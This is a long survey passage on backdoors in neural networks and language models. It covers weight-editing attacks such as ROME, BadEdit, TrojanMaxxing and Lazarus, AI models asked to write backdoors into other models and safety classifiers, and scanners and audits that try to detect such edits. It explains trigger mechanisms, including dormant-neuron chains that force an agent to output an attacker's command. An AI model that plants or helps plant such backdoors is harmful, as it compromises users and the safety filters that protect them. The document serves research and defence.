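This guarantee doesn't cover the handcrafted models. A neural network's VC dimension is typically at least as large as its number of weights, so for a network with a million weights, the guarantee would require an ε far below one in a million. Some of the handcrafted models lost 1 to 3 points of clean accuracy, so the edits changed their answers to at least 1% to 3% of ordinary images.

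The strategy can also be too slow to run. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, and that defence is sometimes easier than learning. One of their examples is a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must involve a leaf many questions deep in either the original tree or the altered one. Random inputs rarely reach such leaves. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about one uniformly random input in 1,000 gets past 20 questions. The defender can therefore reject any input that goes too deep, without learning anything about the tree.

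For general circuits of reasonable size, an attacker can scramble the circuit to hide a backdoor so well that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing, even though the trigger was chosen at random. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. Of these results, this one comes closest to proving the claim by Hong and colleagues. However, it concerns circuits that the attacker has built from cryptographic parts and deliberately scrambled, whereas a handcrafted backdoor consists of a few altered neurons in an otherwise ordinary network.

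## 2022 to 2026: Weight editing reaches language models

Hong and colleagues, whose work appeared at a conference in 2022, edited only image classifiers. That same year, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) presented a formula, named ROME, for rewriting single facts in a language model. Meng, Bau and colleagues wanted to correct mistakes, but others soon used the same kind of edit to plant falsehoods and then backdoors. By November 2026, some language models could carry out such edits themselves when asked.

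A language model predicts text one token, or word piece, at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, in which each token has a list of numbers that passes through the whole network. Each block of the network adds to this list twice. The attention layer adds information from other tokens, and the feed-forward layer adds the result of a calculation on that token's list alone. At the end, the model compares the list with an output embedding for every token in its vocabulary, and the closest matches get the highest logits.

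### Keys, values and the ROME formula

In simplified form, a feed-forward layer adds

Σ aᵢ(h) dᵢ

to the running list h. The activation aᵢ(h) of neuron i is large when h resembles the neuron's input weights, and dᵢ is the neuron's list of output weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that such a layer works like a store of keys and values. A neuron's input weights are a key that certain texts match, and its output weights are the value it then adds. For example, a neuron might respond to mentions of the Eiffel Tower and add numbers that raise the logit of "Paris". Real neurons are rarely that tidy, and many of them usually share one fact.

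ROME therefore treats the layer as a whole. The key k is the list of all its neurons' activations, the value v is everything the layer adds, and the table of output weights W turns one into the other, so v = Wk. To find the right layer, Meng and colleagues blurred the subject of a sentence by adding noise to it, then restored the original numbers in one place at a time to see where this brought back the correct answer. Feed-forward layers in the middle of the network mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME takes the average activations there as the key and uses gradient descent to find a value that would make the model give the new answer. It then computes the new weights directly:

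W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, with u = C⁻¹k / (k · C⁻¹k).

The bracket is the difference between the wanted value and the current one. The update is called rank-one because multiplying a column of numbers by a row of numbers gives a table of rank one. C records how strongly ordinary text uses each entry of the key and each combination of entries, so dividing by C steers the change towards entries that ordinary text rarely uses.

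Suppose W is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1). The fact's key is (1, 1), so the layer adds (2, 1), and the editor wants it to add (2, 4). Suppose also that in ordinary text the first entry of a key has an average square of 9, the second has an average square of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. Then C⁻¹k = (1/9, 1), and its dot product with k is 10/9. Dividing the vector by this number gives u = (0.1, 0.9). The difference between the target and the current output is (0, 3), so the update adds 3 × (0.1, 0.9) = (0.3, 2.7) to the second row of W, which becomes (0.3, 3.7). The fact's key now gives (2, 4).

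An ordinary text with the key (1, 0) used to get (2, 0) and now gets (2, 0.3). Without C, u would be (0.5, 0.5) and the same text would get (2, 1.5), a change five times as large. The drawback is that a text with the key (0, 1) now gets (0, 3.7) instead of (0, 1), but such texts are rare. Hong and colleagues similarly changed neurons that contribute little to the network's output on clean images.

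### A false fact in GPT-J

In July 2023 the company Mithril Security used ROME to edit GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. Mithril uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under EleutherAI's name with one letter missing. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model performed normally on standard benchmarks.

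Anyone who asks about the Moon landing gets the false answer, so the attacker doesn't need to add a separate trigger to the input. The film-review backdoor that used company names as triggers was similar in this respect. The edit is also easier to discover, because an ordinary user may ask that question and know the answer. Benchmarks are unlikely to reveal such an edit, since a few thousand questions cover a tiny share of the facts an attacker could change.

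### BadEdit

In *BadEdit*, Yanzhou Li and colleagues (2024) adapted the editing of false facts to insert backdoors. An edited fact links a subject to an answer, whereas BadEdit links a trigger to a target label or answer. The attacker computes a key by averaging the model's activations at the trigger word over several texts, so that the key depends little on the surrounding words. The attacker also computes a value that leads to the target. A second part of the edit uses clean examples of the same task, which keeps the model accurate when the trigger is absent.

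About 15 examples were enough to insert a backdoor. The researchers reported success rates of up to 100% with little effect on how the models handled ordinary inputs, and the backdoors still worked after fine-tuning.

BadEdit suits attacks that need one label or a short answer. Later work extended such edits to free-form outputs and to triggers that are concepts rather than words. But as Zeng and colleagues note, these edits lose exact control over the tokens as the output gets longer. A likely reason is that the edit stores one value at the trigger's position, and the rest of the network has to turn it into every token that follows. A wrong word or two hardly matters in propaganda but can make a computer command useless.

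### Asking a language model to edit the weights

ROME and BadEdit are fixed procedures that a person has to choose, set up and run. In weight-space programming, the person only describes the wanted behaviour, and a language model decides which weights of another network to change and by how much. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues introduced the term in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* on 2 November 2026, working mainly with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September.

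Their best-known example is a repair, in which they asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra could inspect the weights with Python and had a limited number of test runs. According to *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026), Astra found that the small model often got stuck repeating itself, and traced this to one pattern of numbers that the feed-forward layers of two blocks add to the running list. It subtracted the pattern from 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. In terms of keys and values, it removed part of a stored value.

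The model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that ran into the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. Maier points out that the edit therefore removed an obstacle and added no mathematical skill. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* that the work took 80 Python runs over 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting during an outage. There was only one attempt for each budget of test runs, and the one with 25 runs instead of 50 reached only 14.1%, so a repeat might turn out quite differently.

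Takehi and colleagues also had Astra write small networks from scratch, in a single reply and without tools. One of them plays a miniature version of the game Breakout. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. The original network scored 517 points, and theirs scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra did equally well on mirrored and upside-down versions of the game that exist nowhere else, so it was not recalling a network from its training data.

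These networks work much like the handcrafted backdoor. In the original Breakout network, only 815 of the 20,486 weights are nonzero. The weights into the second layer are so large, up to 1,000, that its neurons act as on/off switches, much like the logic gates of Hong and colleagues. Goworek and colleagues had two language models translate one of these networks into Python code, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Goworek and colleagues conclude that Astra designs a program and compiles it into weights.

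The method does badly on tasks where there is no program to compile. Astra's networks for handwritten digits classified 50% of images correctly, while comparing each image with the average image of each digit gets 82% right. This limit offers little protection against backdoors. Someone who backdoors a finished model only has to add a short rule that connects a trigger to an output, because training has already produced the parts that would be hard to write.

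*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) reports more mixed results for weight-space programming. It set language models 42 tasks and found that they could read small networks and write working controllers but "cannot yet patch language models". The paper highlights scores for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and three smaller models, but not for Astra.

### Five editors and three targets

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) tested the malicious use directly. They gave five language models the weights of a trained network and a description of the intended backdoor. The editing model could inspect and change the weights, but it got no examples of the task or feedback on how well its edit worked, and it could not run the network or compute gradients. It could look up public reference material for the two image networks and read the vocabulary of the target language model.

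The smallest network attacked was a fully connected MNIST digit classifier with about 235,000 parameters. The trigger was a white 3-by-3-pixel patch in the lower right corner, and the target label was 0. All five editors succeeded on 100% of triggered images. Astra changed six parameters, while the others changed between 913 and 8,475.

Clean accuracy stayed at 94.99% in all five cases, probably because the lower right corner of MNIST images is always dark, as Gu and colleagues had checked for BadNets. A weight that multiplies a pixel of value zero adds nothing. An editor can therefore set the weights from that corner to almost anything without changing how the network classifies clean images, though photographs have no such unused corner.

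The other targets were ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. Before the edits, clean accuracy was 91.96% for ResNet-18 and 94.79% for Qwen. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Editing model | ResNet-18: success | ResNet-18: clean accuracy | Qwen: success | Qwen: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
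| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 90.5 | 100 | 94.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 83.5 | 0.9 | 94.5 |
| Kimi-V3 | 100 | 85.8 | 0.9 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 69.5 | 3.5 | 75.5 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 1.3 | 91.6 | 1.0 | 94.8 |

Only Astra succeeded on all three targets. On Qwen, the other four had almost no effect beyond that of the unedited model, which already gave the target label to 0.9% of triggered articles. Small edits could still disrupt a model's behavior on clean inputs. DeepSeek's edit of ResNet-18 changed 29,769 weights, compared with Astra's 83,407, but the edited network classified 24% of clean photographs from other classes as airplanes.

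Astra's result on ResNet-18 goes beyond what Hong and colleagues reported. Its trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the lower right corner, and Hong and colleagues' table has no result for that kind of patch on the same architecture and dataset. Astra also worked without the sample images they had used.

The 100% result on Qwen comes from a narrow test. Wang and colleagues put the trigger word at the end of every article, followed by a fixed template, so the word was always about the same distance from the point where the model chose a label. Sol's notes on its failed edit show that it planned to use this regularity. The test doesn't show whether Astra's backdoor would respond to the same word in the middle of an article. The model also only had to rank four labels, which is much easier to control than free text.

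*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) may help explain why the language model was so much harder for most editors. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image classifiers and asked what they did. It calculated accurately with the first and last layers, but he found no sign that it traced how signals pass through the middle layers. When he renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network without retraining it, Opus still found the two groups of outputs for vehicles and animals, but gave the wrong meaning to every class pair it interpreted. An editor with the same weakness could succeed on a shallow network, where the trigger is only a few steps from the output, and fail on one with many blocks in between. Opus was not among the five editors, so this explanation is a guess.

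Wang and colleagues had incomplete records of the editing attempts. Their figures describe the edited models they got back and don't show how often a new request to Astra would succeed.

### TrojanMaxxing: hidden triggers in pictures

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) attacked vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and answer in text. They gave the models doing the editing far more help than Wang and colleagues did. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 worked as agents in a closed environment, where they had 50 sample images and could run the target model. A separate server scored each attempt on another 50 images that the agent couldn't see. The rules forbade gradients, training and automated search.

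The agent designed the trigger as well as the edit. The trigger could change each pixel by at most 4 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, a change people can't see. In three models that screen images for unsafe content, the backdoor makes the model rate a triggered image as safe. In two models that read text in documents, it makes the model answer with a string the attacker chose. The table gives the range of success rates over three test sets for each task.

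| Model | Editing agent | Success (%) | Weights changed | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard (screening) | Opus 5.5 | 93–98 | 23,757 | 22.52 |
| QwenGuard (screening) | Opus 5.5 | 98–100 | 712,463 | 15.07 |
| QwenGuard (screening) | Mythos 5.2 | 98–100 | 859,668 | 18.95 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (screening) | Opus 5.5 | 98–100 | 632,831 | 9.80 |
| ShieldGemma 2 (screening) | Mythos 5.2 | 98–100 | 13,829 | 29.12 |
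| PaliGemma (documents) | Opus 5.5 | 100 | 404,113 | 10 |
| Qwen2-VL (documents) | Opus 5.5 | 78–100 | 57,447 | 21 |

The largest of these edits modified 0.023% of a model's weights. Scores on clean images changed by at most two points. Anthropic's safety filters stopped another run, in which Mythos was to edit LlavaGuard.

The 78% comes from a set of scanned receipts. The backdoor worked every time on receipts less than 1.5 times as tall as wide, but only 55% of the time on those two to three times as tall as wide. When it failed, the model still didn't give the right answer, but produced a garbled version of the attacker's string. LlavaGuard's failures also came mostly from tall, narrow images. The models resize every image before processing it, which may distort the trigger when the image has an unusual shape.

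In the models that write text, the agents arrived at a design close to the one Hong and colleagues had published. Filters at the start of the image network match the trigger. Neurons that are barely active on clean images carry the signal onwards, and an attention component combines it into a single number that indicates whether the trigger is present. A group of neurons near the start of the language part, one for each token of the target text, then forces the output. Each neuron multiplies a signal for the trigger by a signal for the current position in the text, so it works as an AND gate.

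For ShieldGemma, which outputs only a probability that an image breaks the rules, Opus shifted the final score directly. Mythos instead edited the image network to encode any triggered picture as a blank grey one, which the unedited language part then correctly classifies as safe.

Each completed screening run involved between 2,202 and 3,617 test runs of the target model, although the paper's title uses the term "one-shotting". The agents usually made their first edits early and used 64% to 90% of these test runs to check and repair those edits. Their approach saved training, as well as the human expertise that the earlier attacks required.

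The edits were also fragile when models were converted to a less precise number format, which many users do to save memory. In most of the edited models, the conversion disabled the backdoor or weakened the answers to clean images, and often did both, although the unedited models kept working in the same formats. The exception was the ShieldGemma model edited by Opus, which kept both its backdoor and its answers to clean images.

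### Lazarus: idle neurons in an agent

If an agent types commands on a computer, an attacker can take it over with a short command that fetches a longer program and runs it with the agent's permissions. BadEdit's trouble with long outputs therefore matters less if the attacker can force the model to output a few dozen exact characters. Lazarus, an attack by Zeng and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, does this by reusing neurons in the last feed-forward layer.

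Modern feed-forward layers have a gate. Each neuron has two lists of input weights, g and u, and its activation is

a(h) = silu(g · h) × (u · h), where silu(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The gate is almost closed for strongly negative scores (−0.0005 at z = −10) and open for positive ones (2.86 at z = 3). This serves the same purpose as the guard bias in the handcrafted backdoor.

The attack starts by looking for dormant neurons. Zeng and colleagues switch off a group of neurons and measure how much the model's predictions on clean text change, rather than simply taking the neurons with the smallest activations. They measure the change using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In two of their three models, they could switch off 128 well-chosen neurons in the last layer and keep the average divergence below 0.001.

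The attacker then assigns one dormant neuron to each token of the command. Each neuron's gate opens only if the trigger is somewhere in the context and the model has just written the preceding tokens of the command. The neuron's output weights point towards the embedding of its token, which gives that token the highest logit. Once the model writes the token, the next neuron's gate opens, and this continues until the command is complete. A few hundred steps of gradient descent can then reduce side effects, still changing only these neurons.

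Zeng and colleagues also prove that one neuron per token is enough under certain conditions, mainly that a straight boundary separates the model's internal state after the trigger from its states on clean text. If switching off the chosen neurons causes an average KL divergence of κ, the edit changes the next-token probabilities on the clean texts examined by at most √(κ/2) on average, plus an amount the attacker can make as small as desired. For κ = 0.001, the first term is about 2.2 percentage points. The guarantee does not cover texts unlike those the attacker examined.

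They tested three open models. In the table, the trigger appears while the agent is working, for instance in the output of a program.

| Model | Neurons edited | Training samples | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7 |

The attack also worked on the third model, Gemma-4-31B, where gradient descent considerably raised the success rate for triggers that appear during a task. Zeng and colleagues think that longer tasks may need more training data for both Gemma and Qwen. None of the edited models produced the full command on the clean test texts. The abstract calls Qwen and Gemma "equally vulnerable", which is hard to reconcile with 51%. The figure of 23 samples also slightly understates the data used, because in the Nemotron experiments the researchers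 reduced only the data for the final training and kept the data for choosing the neurons and settings at full size.

The researchers measured these success rates on stored records of an agent's work. At each step, they gave the model the earlier tokens of the command and checked whether it predicted the next one. They also tested Nemotron generating text freely, but they call for tests in which triggered models write and act on their own. In real use, an agent's own earlier steps shape the context, and one wrong token can spoil a command.

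Different agent programs also expect commands in different formats. After a single edit trained on 15 formats, Qwen predicted the complete command in 74.8% of cases for one program whose format was included in training, 26.2% for another such program, and 40.0% for a program whose format was not included.

Without the trigger, the edited Qwen models solved 37 of 88 computer tasks, compared with 41 for the original, a difference that could be due to chance. A user who had only the edited copy would have no reason to suspect a backdoor. The edits are easier to detect in the weights, and Zeng and colleagues built a detector that finds most of their own edits.

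In February 2026, Claude Code, an AI system running Opus 4.5, came up with the central idea that an attacker can edit dormant neurons one by one and chain them together. The researchers then spent months working out the theory and the tests.

### From handcrafted to requested backdoors

Much of the handcrafted attack carried over to language models. Lazarus and several TrojanMaxxing edits also build on parts of the network that clean inputs hardly need, keep them quiet until the trigger appears, and connect them strongly to the target. TrojanMaxxing also fits the trigger and the weights to each other, which Hong and colleagues had done only in part. What the attacker needs has changed more:

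| Attack | Examples | Runs the target while editing | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 50–250 images | Yes | Only to fit the trigger, in one variant |
| BadEdit | About 15 texts | Yes | To find the new values |
| Wang and colleagues | None | No | None |
| TrojanMaxxing | 50 images, plus scores on 50 others | Yes, thousands of times | None |
| Lazarus | 23 to about 2,400 samples, plus data for choosing neurons | Yes | Optional |

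Recognising the trigger has become easier with language models. Hong and colleagues had to carry the trigger's signal through an image network layer by layer, because the network had no existing representation of a checkerboard in the corner. A large language model already represents words and names. Zeng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the inputs to the last feed-forward layer, and these often detected the trigger, sometimes after training on only a few examples. An attacker who edits that layer can therefore rely on the rest of the model to detect the trigger.

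Edited backdoors may have become less resistant to fine-tuning. Unlike a low enough guard bias, the gate in a modern language model never silences a neuron completely, so clean text still produces small gradients that can slowly change the edited weights. Lazarus also puts its whole backdoor in the last feed-forward layer, and Li, Song and colleagues found in 2021 that fine-tuning changes the last layers most.

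## 2022 to 2026: The search for hidden backdoors in language models

Someone who downloads a language model can read every weight and run the model as often as they like, but they don't know whether it has a backdoor, what triggers it or what it does. Neural Cleanse handles this problem in image classifiers by searching for the smallest patch that forces each label, but the same search doesn't work for text.

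Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images, because gradient descent can adjust a pixel gradually, while a text search has to swap one whole token for another. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²² different five-token triggers. A classifier with ten labels also requires only ten searches, one for each possible target, whereas a language model's target could be any text, or a habit such as writing insecure code. And a short input that forces a particular output isn't in itself evidence of a backdoor, because any good model will repeat a sentence when asked.

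### TrojAI and the public contests

Contestants in the Trojan Detection Challenge looked for triggers in Pythia, a family of open language models. Their gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16, where 1 would mean finding every trigger, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). The organisers found that randomly chosen sentences did about as well.

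IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a longer effort called TrojAI. It began in 2019 and eventually covered image processing, cybersecurity, reinforcement learning and language models, according to Peraton's *The IC Is Reining In Trojan AI Intruders*. Research teams built detectors using datasets designed for the programme, and IARPA posted their results on a public leaderboard. After each round, a separate team analysed the conditions under which the detectors worked.

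In January 2026, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) published the programme's conclusions in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. Khilar quotes them as saying that weight analysis works best on smaller models when the defender has a reference set, and does much worse on large, complex ones. Resilience Media (2026) adds that methods for image models often work poorly on language models. It also reports that the programme found "natural Trojans", shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data and that somebody could later exploit. For example, a classifier trained on images in which cows mostly stand on grass may come to rely on the grass. A detector that finds such a shortcut can't show whether an attacker put it there.

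Another contest, the Anti-BAD Challenge (2026), tested how well teams could disable backdoors without damaging the model. The winners averaged 91.0 out of 100 over six tasks, but scored only 76.2 on their weakest. Those scores measure repair, so they are little evidence of whether anyone could have found the backdoors.

### Getting a model to reproduce the poison

The Microsoft scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues released in February 2026 avoids a blind search by collecting training text that the model has memorised and looking for the trigger there. Language models memorise some of their training text, and the researchers found that poisoned models are particularly likely to repeat the poisoned examples. The scanner needs the model's files but no training, no clean copy of the model and no list of suspicious prompts.

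It works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. Group similar outputs, and keep the fragments that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into short candidate triggers, and score each one by its effect on the model.
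4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary prompts, and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

The first step works because a chat model has learned what tends to follow those marks. In a poisoned model, what follows is often a poisoned example, including the trigger and answer. On average, the full trigger appeared in 54% of outputs from poisoned versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 95% of outputs from poisoned versions of Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

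The score in the third step is

L = γA + δH + ζD,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low total is suspicious. A is the average attention that the tokens of an ordinary prompt give to the candidate. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the rest of the prompt largely ignores them, as if the model were processing the trigger separately. H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, a measure of how undecided the model is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed answer therefore lowers H. D is the average log probability of the model's normal answer, scaled by the size of the vocabulary, and it falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

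The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, which has 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini responded less readily to partial triggers.

They tested 47 poisoned models, two downloaded from Hugging Face and the rest their own. In the first task, the trigger makes the model repeat one hostile sentence. In the second, it makes the model write insecure code.

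| Model and task | Poisoned models | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 0.27 billion parameters, fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion, fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini, fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Hugging Face models, 7 and 13 billion, fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | 3 | 3 |
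| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, insecure code | 3 | 2 |

In total, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models backdoored to produce the fixed sentence and five of the six backdoored to produce insecure code. In three of the six misses, it returned a piece of the attacker's sentence instead of the trigger. In the other three, it lost the trigger while sorting the fragments. An earlier scanner, BAIT, reconstructs the attacker's output rather than the trigger. It detected 77% of the Llama models with the fixed sentence, while the new scanner detected 83%. BAIT had not finished scanning the Gemma models after 24 hours.

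None of 13 clean models set off the alarm for fixed sentences, although one came close. With so few models, the actual rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 20%. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no test of the insecure-code alarm on clean models.

The experiment also made memorisation easier, because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed sentence carried the trigger. An attacker who hides a few hundred documents in a huge pretraining set may leave much less to extract, especially after further training. The claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the attacker's aim holds only for the search. The last step uses one alarm for suspiciously similar answers and another for insecure code, so a different kind of misbehaviour would require a new one. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a model to ignore near matches to the trigger,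 or use a trigger that varies with the context.

### Backdoors without poisoned examples

The scanner assumes that the model learned its backdoor from poisoned data. If an attacker calculates new weights directly instead, the model has no poisoned examples to memorise, so the scanner's first step may have nothing to extract.

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) ran a small test of this with a simplified leak probe that generated 39 outputs from each model. One copy of Llama 3.2 had an edit in three tables of feed-forward weights, another had learned a backdoor from poisoned examples, and a third had gone through similar but harmless fine-tuning. Tanveer then compared the weights of all three with the original's. The outlier score in the table is the number of standard deviations by which the most unusual change exceeded the average.

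| Model | Outputs with the attacker's text | Outputs with the trigger | Weight tables changed | Largest outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited weights | 0 of 39 | 0 of 39 | 3 | 20.4 |
| Poisoned data | 31 of 39 | 0 of 39 | 196 | 14.6 |
| Harmless fine-tuning | – | – | 196 | 14.1 |

This result fits the expectation, but it comes from one model of each kind, and the probe was not Microsoft's scanner. The probe didn't extract the trigger from the poisoned model either. An edit to the embeddings leaked differently, so how an attacker edits the weights may also matter.

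The scanner's other signals depend on where the edit is. Lazarus edits only the last feed-forward layer, which comes after all the attention layers. For any given text, the attention pattern is therefore identical to the original model's and cannot reveal the edit. The trigger should still make the output more predictable and unlike the normal answer, but the scanner can measure this only if the trigger is already among its candidates.

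Lazarus edits may occasionally leak the command. Zeng and colleagues report that when the edited Nemotron model generated text freely without the trigger, it wrote the full command in about three of 2,169 runs. An investigator who saw such a leak would learn the command but not the trigger.

### Traces in the edited neurons

Two researchers behind the Microsoft scanner, Severi and Bullwinkel, also worked on Lazarus, and its detector takes a different approach. It reads only the weights and needs no clean copy of the model. Zeng and colleagues built the detector from five measurements, which use the neurons' two lists of input weights, g and u, and their lists of output weights, d:

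- how closely g and u point in the same direction, since the basic version of the attack makes them equal
- how closely d points towards a single token
- how long d is compared with other neurons' output lists
- whether the lengths of g, u and d, multiplied together, are unusually large or small
- whether the same neuron ranks near the top or bottom of the layer on all three lengths

The first three follow from how the attack works and use only the neuron with the longest d. The last two came from an AI system's analysis and cover every neuron. For the ranking, the detector adds up ln(N/r) over the three lengths, where N is the number of neurons and r is the neuron's rank on that length, counted from the nearer end. In a layer of 12,000 neurons, one that comes second on all three lengths scores 3 × ln 6,000 = 26.1, while one in the middle on all three scores 3 × ln 2 = 2.1.

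Zeng and colleagues combined the measurements in a simple statistical model. They trained it on 151 checkpoints (saved copies of models) and tested it on 66 others.

| Measurements | Edited checkpoints caught | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three from the attack's design | 28 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| Two from the AI analysis | 32 of 35 | 10 of 31 |
| All five | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

All 114 edited checkpoints in the study came from three base models with two triggers each, and most differ only in the settings for the final training, so the 35 edited checkpoints are not 35 independent attacks. For nearly every test case, the training data included closely related checkpoints. The study therefore provides little evidence of how well the detector would work on edits in another layer or edits made by TrojanMaxxing.

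Even within this family, an attacker could try to stay below the threshold. Zeng and colleagues prove that if each token of the command has one neuron and the edit has a certain minimum strength, the product of the lengths of each edited neuron's three lists must be at least a certain value. Splitting the edit across more neurons lowers this minimum for each one. They built a 60-neuron edit to cover several agent formats, but it wasn't among the checkpoints they used for the detector.

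Scanning a public site would also produce many false alarms. If one model in 1,000 had such an edit, a scan of 100,000 models at these rates would catch about 91 of the 100 edited ones and flag about 9,700 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have the edit.

### Language models as auditors

Zeng and colleagues also asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to audit all 217 checkpoints. Each audit was a new session of up to two hours. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no clean copy, no hint about the trigger and no access to the attack's code. It had to call the checkpoint tampered or clean, or say that it couldn't decide. In the table, "no decision" includes four audits that failed.

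| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra caught more edits and was almost always right when it called a checkpoint edited, but it never cleared any checkpoint, so a user who wanted approval before installing a model would never have received it. Opus cleared most of the clean checkpoints but also 47 of the edited ones, so about a third of its "clean" verdicts were wrong in this mix of clean and edited checkpoints. Wrongly clearing a checkpoint is more dangerous than withholding approval, because the user would go on to install the edited model.

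Such audits can easily mislead. In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven edited neurons in a Nemotron checkpoint and recovered the attacker's text, but an example in its instructions happened to name one of those neurons. Given the unedited Nemotron and the same instructions, it mistook a normal feature of the network for tampering.

### Reading the trigger from a fine-tune

Khilar's method is designed to identify the trigger without running the suspect model. The auditor needs the suspect's base model and at least six harmless fine-tunes of that base, one of which serves as the reference. If training made a certain token a trigger, the weights that process this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens.

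For each token k, the method computes

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where ΔW is the difference between a table of weights in the suspect and the same table in the reference. The list x(k) is what the layer receives for that token, measured on the trusted base model. The double bars give the length of the result, and the average runs over the tables that read the token at that point in the network.

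These raw values are almost useless, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the task. In two unrelated harmless fine-tunes, the values had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own values among the harmless models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) is the token's average there and s(k) is its standard deviation. Suppose one token has a value of 0.90 in the suspect, against an average of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Its z is 0.5. Another has only 0.50, but its average is 0.20 and its standard deviation 0.05, so its z is 6, and it ranks first. The method repeats this at several places in the early layers and reports the token with the highest z.

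Khilar tested the method on models that had learned to name capital cities but to agree with any wrong answer the user suggested after a two-word trigger. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token out of about 50,000 was part of the trigger. Khilar built most of these triggers after finalizing the method. However, none of the models had more than 0.5 billion parameters, an eighth of the training examples contained the trigger, and the task was artificial.

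The method still worked in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the first few layers untrained. It failed in all eight models where the attacker left more layers untrained and disguised them with random noise, and the backdoors in those models still worked. When an attacker who knew the formula added it to the training loss as a penalty, the method missed the trigger in all eight models Khilar built. The penalty didn't weaken the attack or reduce clean accuracy. The trigger still ranked first in at least one place in each of those networks, so reporting one candidate per place would have found it. Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms that would cause.

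Finding the trigger doesn't show where the backdoor is. When Khilar restored all the weights the method reads to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. The method also identified the trigger in one model whose backdoor no longer worked.

Removal had mixed results too. One pass of fine-tuning on clean data left the attack's success rate at 99%. Changing the early layers so that they no longer responded to the recovered token cut the rate from 100% to 14% on average over 17 models, but three of the 17 kept a working backdoor or lost too much of their normal performance. In one of those three, the method had picked "capital", a word from the ordinary task. In a comparison on six models, deleting the recovered token from every prompt left an average success rate of 5%, compared with 10% for the weight change.

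### Blind forensics

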